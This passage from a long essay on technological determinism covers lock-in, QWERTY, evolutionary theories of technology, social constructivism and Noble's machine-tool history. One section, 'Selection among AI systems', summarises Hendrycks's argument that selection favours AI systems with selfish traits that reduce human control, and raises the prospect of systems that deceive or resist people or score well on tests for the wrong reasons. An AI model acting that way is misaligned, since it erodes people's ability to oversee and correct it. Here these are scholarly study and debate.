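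Until one technology leads by 21 users, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random, as if each new user tossed a coin. With enough users, one technology is certain to reach that lead, which takes 441 users on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if A happens to receive the first ten orders, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent. If users gained nothing from each other's choices, the same ten orders would hardly matter, because later users would keep dividing about equally. Arthur writes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that such small events "are not always averaged away".

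The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose each user of B added 0.52 units for later users instead of 0.5. With a thousand users, B would give even people who prefer A 520 units, while A with the same number of users would give them only 510. A could still win by getting far enough ahead early.

Arthur's model leaves out most of what Hughes studied, including companies that lobby or advertise and engineers whose careers depend on the result. It also assumes that users cannot agree among themselves to switch, though sometimes they can. In 1886, railway companies across the southern United States were able to convert some 11,500 miles of track to a nearly standard gauge in about two days because they had planned it together.

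### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had won because of its early start. Its inventors arranged the keys in the 1870s, partly to stop the typewriter from jamming. Typists then learned the layout because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited wartime US Navy tests in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results were right, the world had kept an inferior keyboard for decades.

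The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence was poor. The Navy's tests had weak controls, and Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout took about a month to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than typists who had extra practice on QWERTY instead. Liebowitz and Margolis added that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers would have been eager to provide it. A defender of David could answer that a retrained typist might leave for another firm, but an employer would recover the cost if the typist stayed just ten days.

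Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about efficiency. Most computers now let users change the keyboard layout for free, yet few do, which suggests that the gain is too small to justify learning a new one. But their criticism does not refute Arthur's model, in which the winning technology may be better than its rivals, worse or about as good. QWERTY shows that an early start can keep a standard in place for more than a century, though it is poor evidence that people lost much as a result.

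### What has broken momentum

Hughes thought only something as large as a war could divert a system with momentum. The history of British electricity partly supports him. London's small companies and local authorities had a momentum of their own, which had defeated Merz in 1905. In 1917 he tried again, arguing that Britain would need regional networks to survive industrial competition after the war. Parliament passed a law in 1919, but it let officials only persuade companies to cooperate, not compel them, and few cooperated. A later committee reported that people in Tasmania and Shanghai used more electricity per head than people in Britain. In 1926 a new law created the Grid, the world's first national supply system. The war had helped to change opinion, but the old arrangement lasted until Parliament created stronger powers.

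More often, a rival system has taken away the customers. Sovacool and colleagues describe how electric streetcars spread through American cities after 1888, until nearly all towns of more than 10,000 people had them. Unlicensed taxis began to take their passengers in about 1914, and some companies lost as much as half their traffic. Private cars later did more lasting damage. In France, railways carried over 70 per cent of land freight in the 1920s but less than 40 per cent by the 1970s, as freight moved to lorries. In such cases people stopped depending on one large system mainly by coming to depend on another.

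Even a cheaper rival can meet resistance. South Africa's state power company, Eskom, delayed signing contracts with independent producers of wind and solar power, although the price of that power had fallen by more than half in three years.

British coal declined under several pressures at once. Smog killed thousands in London in 1952, and Parliament responded with clean air laws that pushed households towards other fuels. Imported oil grew cheaper. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, regarded the miners as a monopoly and was determined to weaken them. After the electricity industry was privatised in the 1990s, power companies turned to natural gas. Production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

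## Technology described as an evolving organism

Hughes explained why a system lasts by what people would lose if it stopped. Other writers have compared technology to a living thing, with ancestors, descendants and tendencies that no engineer gave it. The comparison appeared soon after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, finds what may be the first example in a review of July 1860 by Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray. Gray described how owners try a new rig or rudder on an old boat, keep the designs that work best and let the others wear out, so that one original kind of boat gives rise to scows, skiffs and sloops. He used the comparison to explain Darwin's theory, but others soon made the more ambitious attempt to explain machines with it.

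Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that cause some individuals to leave more offspring than others. A theory that technology evolves therefore has to specify what varies, what later technologies inherit, and what selects among the variants. It should also explain something we could not learn just from what inventors tried and what people bought.

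### Butler's machines and their bees

Samuel Butler, who had left England to farm sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin's book there and wrote to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. A later footnote gives an example of a vestigial organ, the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, left over from a flat base that kept the hot pipe off the table. Butler says that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, treated kindly because machines would still need them for repairs and reproduction. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

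Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. In the part called *The Machines*, a scholar from that country argues that machines can have a reproductive system even if they need people to reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and people could play the same part for machines. The scholar also compares a complicated machine to a city, and says that other machines specialise in making each of its parts, so it does not matter that no steam engine ever built another.

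A manufacturer can advance machinery while thinking only of profit, just as a bee helps clover reproduce while looking only for food. The scholar argues that machines cannot struggle with each other, so people do it for them, and anyone who keeps inferior machines falls behind. This is close to Ellul's argument from competition, and it doesn't require machines to have wishes. The scholar's remark about engine drivers doesn't require this either. A driver can stop the train whenever he wants, but he chooses to stop only where others have told him to, because he depends on them for food and warmth.

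The scholar also considers the reply that people let a machine survive only while it serves them. He answers that servants can become masters by small steps, and that humanity would die out in six weeks if all machines and all knowledge of how to make them vanished. This shows that people depend on machines, but not that machines rule them. People also depend on wheat, and farmers still decide which wheat to sow. His opponents, who are content to be ruled by machines, better explain why people might not resist. In the concluding part of *The Machines*, he reports their view that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", which anticipates Mumford's bribe by almost a century. The scholar rejects this view with horror and expects the country to stop mechanical progress. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that opens the argument,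 he says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine.

A second Erewhonian writer disagrees. He calls man a "machinate mammal" whose tools are extra limbs. He describes a spade as a longer forearm and a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, people are the ones evolving, and machines are part of them. Butler had tried the same idea in an 1865 article. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so describing technology in evolutionary terms does not establish whether machines serve people or the reverse.

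Butler wanted the theory to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible, and did not mean it as a prophecy. In a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project lists as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". His hidden target was an eighteenth-century defence of religion by Bishop Joseph Butler. His preface to the second edition of *Erewhon* calls its chapters on machines an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". That warning fairly applies to his analogy with clover and bees, but the point about competition would hold without it.

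### Invention by combination

Brian Arthur's model of lock-in concerns the choice between existing technologies, but he has also tried to explain where new ones come from. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he accepts that helicopters and mobile phones improve through variation and selection, but argues that nobody could have arrived at the jet engine by making small changes to a piston engine. He thinks new kinds of technology come from combining old ones, a process he calls *combinatorial evolution*.

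Arthur's example of combination in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) is the laser printer. In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox, wanted a printer that could handle images and different sizes of type. He combined three existing technologies, using a computer to steer a laser that drew the page on the drum of a photocopier. But combination alone could not lead from flint tools to a hospital scanner, so Arthur adds that people sometimes use existing instruments to harness a newly discovered phenomenon. Magnetic resonance imaging, for example, uses the way certain atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field. Each such discovery supplies new parts for later combinations.

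In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested the idea with logic circuits. They began with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program randomly wired together between two and twelve existing circuits and compared the result with a list of useful functions. If the new circuit came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit had, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it and could use it as a component in later circuits.

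The program produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers within 64,000 steps when given a list of goals chosen to help build adders. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so it could hardly have found this one by trying combinations at random. It succeeded because it had kept circuits for simpler tasks. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, the *full adder*, which adds two bits and a carried digit, the program failed to build even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

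In this theory, variation comes from combining components, inheritance from the components that new devices reuse, and selection from needs. The theory explains why a device can be wanted long before anyone builds it, which demand alone does not explain. Sailors in fog would have welcomed radar in 1800, but nobody could have built it before radio, and nobody would have developed the parts of a radio without some earlier use for them. The theory also helps to explain why several inventors often reach the same device at the same time. It does not explain where the needs come from. Arthur and Polak wrote their program's list of needs themselves, and when they replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary functions, the program did worse. In history, people supply most of the needs, though technologies create some too, as cars created a need for petrol stations.

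The experiment also leaves out the cost of replacing components. In some runs, the program discovered a circuit for logical implication before the simpler one for negation. It used the implication circuit heavily at first, then less as it found cheaper components. The program could put a better part into every existing circuit at no cost, unlike Hughes's power companies or the users in Arthur's own model of lock-in.

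### Inventors, mergers and breeders

*An -ology of technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Arthur's book, examines whether technology has anything like genes, mutation and natural selection. One difficulty with the analogy is that mutations happen without regard to what an organism needs, whereas inventors think ahead. Starkweather, for example, considered other designs, including some that used cathode-ray screens, before he chose the laser. Arthur and Polak concede that engineers today rarely throw components together at random. A defender of the analogy can reply that inventors are much better at foreseeing whether a device will work than what it will lead to. The engineers who developed radio were not trying to make radar possible. On this view, variation in technology is close to blind over a century, even though it is deliberate in the short run.

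Technologies also merge far more freely than animal species do. A laser printer descends from computers, lasers and photocopiers, so its ancestry looks more like a web than a tree. Arthur accepts this, and notes that some bacteria share genes in a similar way. Butler's scholar had already said that the higher machines have "a large number of parents". This weakens the theory only a little, but it makes "lineage" a less precise term for machines than for animals.

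The more serious objection is that people do the selecting, as breeders do with dogs. Arthur says that technology creates itself with the help of human beings, much as a coral reef creates itself with the help of small organisms. But engineers and their customers, unlike coral polyps, can discuss what they are building. The best reply is that selection by people can still produce results that nobody selected. Breeders of bulldogs wanted short faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. This is true and important, but it is the familiar point about unintended consequences, which an economist could make without mentioning evolution. So the evolutionary account adds most when it explains the order in which inventions become possible, and much less when it explains why people adopt one invention and not another.

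### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, treats all technology as one entity in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls this entity the *technium* and includes laws, institutions and works of art in it as well as machines. In an earlier essay with the same title, published on his website The Technium, Kelly explains that the technium's wants "are not deliberations, but rather tendencies". For example, a bacterium drifts towards food without knowing that it needs any, and the owner of a large machine may say that it "wants" to stall in certain conditions. Kelly thinks physics and mathematics leave only a few good solutions to many problems, so he expects that if beings on other planets discovered electricity, some of their devices would resemble ours.

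In his review of the book for American Scientist (2011), the historian David Nye reports that Kelly lists thirteen things technology tends to increase: efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialisation, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. Nye finds the list arbitrary and its items hard to reconcile, since more complexity may well mean less efficiency. The earlier essay has a somewhat different list, which includes increasing the density of power and playing "the infinite game".

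Kelly's account relies more on convergence than on selection, which weakens the comparison with bacteria. Bacteria drift towards food because those that did so left more descendants. There has only ever been one technium, so competition with others cannot have given it any tendencies. Kelly regrets having a single example, but only because it makes the tendencies harder to detect. He could answer that feedback and physical limits are enough to produce a tendency, as they are in the machine that stalls. That works for energy efficiency, because fuel costs money and physics limits how an engine can save fuel, but it is hard to see how it would work for beauty or freedom.

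Nye also asks why, if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas did not develop the wheel. But potters in ancient Mexico did make small clay animals that ran on wheels, though the region had no draught animals to pull a cart. This supports Kelly only in part, because people on two continents had the same idea but what they did with it depended on their surroundings.

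Kelly welcomes the process he describes. *Big Systems*, a page on his website, lists the book's theses, including a "moral obligation to increase technology" on the grounds that technology increases people's opportunities. Butler's scholar had a similar view of machines as a new form of life but wanted to destroy three centuries of inventions. The biological comparison doesn't settle which of them is right, because a lineage can flourish at the expense of the species it depends on or to that species' benefit. Nye objects that if technology were bound to bring progress, there would be little point in regulating it. But Kelly also writes that although we cannot stop new technologies, "the character of each technology is up to us", which would still leave regulators much to do.

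### Haff's technosphere

The American geologist Peter Haff is more uneasy. In *Technosphere* (2023), he defines the technosphere as the network of all the world's people and technological artefacts, and describes it as undesigned, autonomous and having agency. He had earlier set out six rules for how it works in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014). Under the rule of *impotence*, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. Under the rule of *control*, nobody can control a system that is capable of more kinds of behaviour than they are. The rule of *provision* is more comforting, because under it the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can live and function, though it does not protect anyone the system can do without.

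Haff sees a dilemma in the technosphere's growing energy consumption, because people need that consumption to discover and apply the knowledge that would improve their situation. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, asks whether sustaining such a system would endanger humanity.

There is only one technosphere too, so Darwin's account of selection among competing variants adds little to Haff's theory. The theory is mainly about scale and dependence, and it is largely right that individuals cannot significantly influence the technosphere. But most individuals cannot significantly influence a parliament either, and parliaments can change large technical systems, as the British Parliament did when it reorganised the country's electricity supply in 1926. A regulator also does not have to match everything a system can do. For example,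 an inspector can limit the pressure in a boiler without predicting how each molecule of steam will move.

Other critics object to the biological language. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) argues that Haff makes human labour look like part of a natural metabolism, which takes the politics out of it and hides the violence involved in producing waste. *Gaian Systems* goes further and describes him as a champion of the technosphere's interests. That seems harsh, since he can describe those interests without approving of them. But the first criticism has force, because if we say that the technosphere consumes coal, we may forget to ask who owns the mine and who breathes the smoke.

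### Selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a serious version of Butler's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ from one another, developers copy and build on those that succeed, and the ones that companies and customers prefer become more common. Hendrycks concluded that the most successful systems would probably have selfish traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, defines these as traits that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". A system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish in this sense because it reduces human control.

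Because the definition requires no selfish motive, the conclusion is easier to reach. A perfectly obedient system would qualify if it were so useful that people let it make their decisions. Butler's steam engine would also qualify. Whether selection also favours systems that deceive or resist people is a separate question, which depends on what developers reward and what they can detect.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since replied, in *The Selfish Machine?*, that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Breeders selected dogs for docility, and developers can likewise select AI systems for obedience. This reply is good where developers can observe the trait they want, but weaker where they have to rely on test scores. Developers may then favour systems that do well on the tests for some other reason, much as breeders who selected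 bulldogs for short faces also gave them breathing problems.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. Butler made a similar exception in his letter, since he thought machines would depend on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Software is much easier to copy than a steam engine, although each copy still needs a computer and electricity.

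## The constructivist objection that technologies could have been otherwise

Social constructivists also describe technology in terms of variation and selection, but in their account the selecting is done by groups of people who want different things. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) borrows from the sociology of science the rule that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A historian who looks for social causes of some physicists' belief in N-rays, which do not exist, should not explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist. Applied to technology, the rule means that historians should not explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because that assumes a standard of working that people may still have been arguing about when they chose the design.

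### One bicycle, several machines

The usual history of the bicycle runs in a line from the high-wheeled "Ordinary", or penny-farthing, to the modern machine. In this history, Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a fairly low front wheel and a chain, is an important step, and other designs of the time are amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker point out that the Bicyclette failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the supposed mistakes. Cyclists in the 1880s saw a range of designs as serious rivals.

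Pinch and Bijker therefore begin with *relevant social groups*, whose members attach the same meaning to an object. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the Ordinary for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it, though in 1885 a magazine told one young lady that cycling might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday. People who hated bicycles also count as a group, and some of them pushed sticks into the wheels.

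The pedals of an Ordinary turned the front wheel directly, so a rider needed a bigger wheel to go faster at the same pedalling rate. At sixty turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel travels at about ten miles an hour and a 40-inch wheel at about seven. The young sportsmen saw a fast and manly machine, and manufacturers built even larger wheels for them. Women and older men saw a dangerous one, because a large stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. Manufacturers responded to them by lowering the front wheel, moving the saddle back or putting the small wheel in front. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there was no single high-wheeler, since the "macho machine" and the "unsafe machine" led to different designs. They call this *interpretative flexibility*.

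### How the argument ended

The argument over a design reaches *closure* when the groups no longer see a problem, whether or not anyone has solved it. Advertising can sometimes persuade them of this. The makers of the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous.

People can also come to accept a technology by redefining the problem it solves. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at how it looked. Then somebody raced on it and outpaced every rival. Officials soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start, and before long no serious racer used anything else. The sportsmen and the public had accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how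 to go fast. By 1898, after nineteen years of rival designs, everyone took for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a diamond frame, a chain to the rear wheel and air tyres.

Pinch and Bijker add that nothing made speed the natural test, and that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads. They are right, but once people had chosen speed as the test, no group could decide which tyre would pass it. The chain had a similar advantage. It can turn the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel with a chain goes as far as a 56-inch wheel without one. This gave sportsmen speed and cautious riders safety, and it is hard to believe that the high-wheeler could have competed with it for long. The modern bicycle might have arrived later, or with springs instead of air tyres, but the range of likely outcomes was limited.

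### The accuracy of missiles

Nuclear missiles are a harder case for constructivists, because many people thought that technology itself drove the arms race. *Reviews* (APS, 1994), from a newsletter for physicists, describes this view as the accepted wisdom. American missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s. A missile that lands close enough can destroy an enemy missile in its underground silo, which may tempt each side to strike first. Halving the distance by which a missile misses does as much as making its warhead eight times as powerful, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power.

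In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie traces the history of missile guidance and denies that accuracy was a natural or inevitable result of technical change. It improved because particular organisations wanted it and won arguments with others that had different priorities. The US Air Force wanted to hit military targets, while the Navy built its first submarine missiles to threaten cities, for which a miss of a mile mattered much less. Airlines bought the same kind of guidance, which calculates position from measured acceleration, but they wanted it to be cheap and reliable, and the accuracy of their systems changed little after about 1970. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 rocket but developed significantly different missiles.

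MacKenzie found mostly ordinary office politics behind all this. He writes, in a passage quoted on a blog by Beauman (2020), that such politics looks "intricate, devious, and boring" to outsiders, who find simple stories about technology easier to remember.

The comparison with airlines is the best evidence, because the technology was similar and the customers were different. It shows that engineers could have improved guidance in other ways, but not that either superpower could easily have stopped pursuing accuracy. The Soviet Union also made its missiles more accurate, and MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that the threat of war forces technical change, because states expect defeat if they fall behind. An arms race between bureaucracies may be as hard to leave as one driven by the technology, although governments can at least negotiate about it.

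### What counts as working

Klein and Kleinman argue in *The Social Construction of Technology* that technical requirements leave room for several designs, so any resulting design could have been different. Designing stops when the groups involved accept that something works, and they may judge this by different standards. In France in 1784, admirers of the brocade loom praised it for employing twice as many workers as the plain-cloth loom, while English manufacturers wanted machines that saved labour. Soviet factory managers, whose rewards depended on short-term output, avoided new products that would require retooling. IG Farben and the American company Du Pont both made ammonia and methanol by high-pressure processes, but only IG Farben went on to make petrol from coal. MacKenzie and Wajcman collect these examples, which count against Ellul's comparison of technical choice with arithmetic.

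Pinch and Bijker discuss a limit to this argument raised by the sociologist Michael Mulkay. He noted that television obviously means different things in different settings, but that it is much harder to show that what counts as a "working television set" also varies. Pinch and Bijker answer that rival meanings of the high-wheeler led to physically different bicycles. This only partly answers Mulkay, because all those bicycles could carry a rider down the road, while no group would find that a television without a picture works. Groups mostly disagree about which working machine is best.

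Constructivists also think that believing technology follows a natural path does harm. MacKenzie and Wajcman say that this belief makes people passive. It can also be self-fulfilling. According to a review in Books and Culture, MacKenzie concluded that the laser gyroscope came to dominate aircraft navigation largely in this way. Manufacturers who expect one device to win have reason to spend money on it and neglect its rivals, which makes it more likely to win.

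### Winner's reply

Winner attacked the constructivists in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). A black box is a device that people use without knowing how it works. Constructivists had promised to open the box, and Winner thought they had found little inside that mattered. He accused them of "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice", because they explained why one design had prevailed but seldom asked how it then affected people's sense of themselves, their communities or the distribution of power.

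Winner also objected that studies of relevant social groups leave out people who had no say. Klein and Kleinman discuss the related charge of pluralism, that the programme treats groups as roughly equal and so hides differences in power.

The air tyre, though not Winner's example, illustrates both objections. In the 1890s the demand for tyres helped create a rubber boom. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced villagers in the Congo to gather wild rubber, and took hostages or killed people when a village did not bring enough. To decide whether a group is relevant, Pinch and Bijker first ask whether the object has any meaning for its members. Most of these villagers had probably never seen a bicycle, so they would fail this test, although the tyre affected them far more than it affected any racing cyclist.

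Some scholars sympathetic to the programme accept part of the criticism. Pinch and Bijker had left the connection between design and wider politics for later research. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether their programme can deal with conflict between groups, and tries to supply the missing context. The history of mountain bikes also shows that closure can be temporary, since mountain bikers took up suspension about a century after the air tyre had made sprung frames seem unnecessary.

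In *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, Aibar rejects the further charge that constructivists are relativists and so cannot take a stand on anything. He says that Winner misunderstands both their relativism and how people reach judgements. This reply seems right, because someone who learns that a harmful design was only one of several possibilities may well condemn it more strongly.

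Winner's complaint that constructivists left out the consequences of technology still holds, but it does not show that they were wrong about how some designs win out over others. A guide to determinism from Aberystwyth University warns against concluding that technologies have no consequences merely because their relation to society is complicated. It quotes the critic Raymond Williams, who called it "a kind of madness" to be determined not to be deterministic.

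### From single cases to large patterns

Detailed cases also leave open whether large patterns could have been different. Each commuter can decide when to drive to work, but traffic engineers can still predict the rush hour. Similarly, every bicycle and missile might have been designed differently, and the world might still have ended up with mass-produced vehicles and accurate weapons. Most constructivist studies, such as David Noble's history of machine tools, follow one technology over a few decades. The empirical turn in philosophy has the same limitation. Dafoe has argued that determinism becomes more plausible at larger scales.

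Scholars need to compare whole societies to find out whether a large pattern could have been different. Hughes's comparison of Berlin, London and Chicago gives some support to both sides, because the three cities built different systems but all adopted electricity. A shared outcome was not necessarily inevitable, since countries also copy, trade with and conquer one another. For the largest patterns there is only one modern world to study, and the question may have no firm answer. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* tries to combine studies of particular designs with the older critics' concern about technological civilisation as a whole, and gives climate change as an example of that civilisation's general crisis.

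### Why people still believe in determinism

By the end of the twentieth century, determinism was out of fashion among scholars. Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, cites Winner's 2001 observation that much scholarship aimed to discredit it. But determinism survived in government policy and everyday talk, and MacKenzie and Wajcman call it the dominant account in the mass media. Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, treats this survival as something scholars have to explain. Constructivists have little ground to object, since their own rule is to look for the causes of beliefs they think false as well as those they think true.

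Belief in determinism probably persists partly because it describes most people's situation fairly well. By the time an office worker has to use new software, the arguments about its design have ended, and the worker can do little except adapt. The belief can also be convenient, since a manager who calls the software inevitable does not have to defend buying it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds similar assumptions in current talk about AI, in which people can at most hope to put up "guardrails", and asks whether constructivists have a "PR problem".

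### Which earlier claims the cases refute

The constructivist cases refute the idea that science or efficiency fixes a single path for each technology, so Ellul's automatism fails as he stated it. Ogburn's claim about inevitable inventions holds only if "invention" is defined so loosely that a penny-farthing and a safety bicycle count as the same one.

Many of the other claims are unaffected. Hughes's theory of momentum fits the bicycle, which was still a young technology in the 1880s. The rival offices in MacKenzie's account of missiles resemble Galbraith's technostructure. Winner's reverse adaptation happens mostly after closure, a period that constructivists seldom studied. Heidegger would say that the Air Force and the Navy both treated the world as something to put in order, whichever missile they preferred.

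The claim that technology is autonomous also survives in part, because a technology that could have been otherwise may still be one that nobody could have steered. In Arthur's model of lock-in, either technology can win, but no user decides which. Dunlop wanted a smoother ride and did not plan the tyre's success in racing or the rubber boom. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves write that technologies typically emerge, or fail to emerge, from processes in which no one group plays a dominant role. Constructivists have shown that the outcome depends on what people do, but to show that people are in control, they would also have to show that some group, or several acting together, could have foreseen the outcome and brought about a different one.

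## What drives technology if no one steers it

If technology has no logic of its own and nobody plans its overall course, something else has to explain why so much of it develops in the same direction. One possible explanation is that the people who own factories and pay for research choose designs that suit them, and others have to live with the results. Another is that competition pushes rivals to adopt whatever gives an advantage, even if all of them would rather not.

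### Two ways to automate a lathe

The historian David Noble made the best-known case that ownership drives technology. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), he studied machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts for other machines. A skilled machinist traditionally guided the cutter with cranks and levers. Factories used these machines mainly for small batches, so engineers who wanted to automate them needed a quick way to switch from one part to another.

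After the Second World War, engineers had two methods of automating machine tools. In *record-playback*, which General Electric demonstrated in 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape then guided the machine as it made copies. In *numerical control*, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then turned that description into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which weaves a pattern worked out on paper and punched into cards.

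Record-playback needed no computer or programmers, and it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. But General Electric sold only one system, and the buyer soon converted it to numerical control. Noble thinks this was mainly because managers wanted to take control of the work from machinists. Machinists often held down their output to protect their piece rates. In 1946, a union with many machinists among its leaders won a long strike at General Electric's plant in Schenectady, where the engineers developed record-playback. With record-playback, the machinist who made the tape still set the pace. One engineer who saw a demonstration objected that he wanted a machine to "do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup of General Electric recalled that numerical control gave control to management, and asked "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

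A 1968 British study by Erik Christenson suggests that managers had understood the difference correctly. Christenson found six record-playback machines in use, and the machinists using them had kept both their control of the process and their old pay scale. The sample is small, but it shows that the choice of method could matter to the people who used it.

### What the Air Force paid for

The US Air Force, as well as the machinists' employers, influenced how numerical control developed. It wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, and between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology. At first only one machine-tool company invested its own money. The Air Force then paid for more than a hundred machines in its contractors' factories and backed a programming language, APT, that could direct a cutter along five axes at once. APT needed large computers and mathematically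 trained programmers, which few small firms could afford. Noble argues that APT held back simpler languages for a decade.

Military demand makes the managers' motives harder to establish. Noble concedes that record-playback could not do the most complex work the Air Force wanted. It also copied any errors in the pattern the machine followed, and its motors added more during recording and playback. A firm that wanted military contracts had good reason to choose numerical control even if it trusted its machinists. But Noble estimates that machinists could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs, so the Air Force's needs don't explain why nobody developed record-playback for ordinary workshops. Managers' preferences may be part of the explanation. Another part is that General Electric offered the system only to machine-tool builders, and one of its managers thought the workshops would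 have wanted it if they had known about it.

Critics disagreed sharply about the book. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, the historian Carroll Pursell predicted it would become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, called its approach dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought it neglected chronology and economic explanations.

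In a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the head of a tool-and-die software company, objected that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees owned 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment. But those plants also owned 60 per cent of all machine tools, so small plants had about their proportionate share. If the cost of the early machines had shut small plants out, it was no longer doing so by 1983.

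### What happened on the shop floor

Kuttner also said that the machines worked well only under an experienced machinist, and Noble largely agreed. Managers had expected unskilled operators to load the metal and press a button. But tools wear, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so most firms had to put skilled people back on the machines. Operators often turned a dial to run the job at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the job at 130 per cent, and others locked the dial, which stopped operators from making the adjustments needed to make good parts. Owners chose the design but did not get the obedient workforce they had hoped for.

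Comparing two factories shows how much depended on power rather than on the machine. In the late 1970s, General Electric's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, used the same kind of computerised machine tools. Only supervisors and programmers could change a program at Lynn, while operators at Kongsberg did so routinely and a strong union took part in decisions about new systems. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators could not write their own programs. They gave technical reasons, but after he answered each one, they admitted that they didn't want operators to write programs.

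Later evidence gives some support to both Noble and his critics. The economic study *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that industries more exposed to these machines between 1970 and 2010 increased output per worker and cut production jobs. That supports Smith's complaint about neglected economic explanations. But union members were shielded from the job losses, which supports Noble's view that the effects depend on the relative strength of the parties. The study does not show whether record-playback would have raised productivity as much.

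Ownership seems to explain the most when firms are sheltered from competition. The aircraft companies could afford an expensive and unreliable method because the Air Force was paying. Their managers could therefore act on a preference for control that might have ruined a firm spending its own money. But the Air Force was paying because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, so competition was an underlying cause even in Noble's own case.

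### Dafoe's family of claims

Noble wrote that technology "does not necessitate" and only offers possibilities from which people choose. The historian Lynn White had similarly written that a new device merely opens a door. Allan Dafoe replies that military and economic competition forces people to go through it. He developed this view in a 2015 article. He recalls that scholars in the department where he began his doctorate regarded determinism as a straw man.

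The article observes that people mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss claims they disagree with. Dafoe applies it to any claim that puts greater emphasis on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society. This is much looser than Bimber's definition and includes most of Winner and Hughes. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he described the main members of the family:

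- *Technological politics* is the claim that people can pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- *Technological momentum* is Hughes's theory of large systems.
- *Unintended consequences* include Winner's technological drift.
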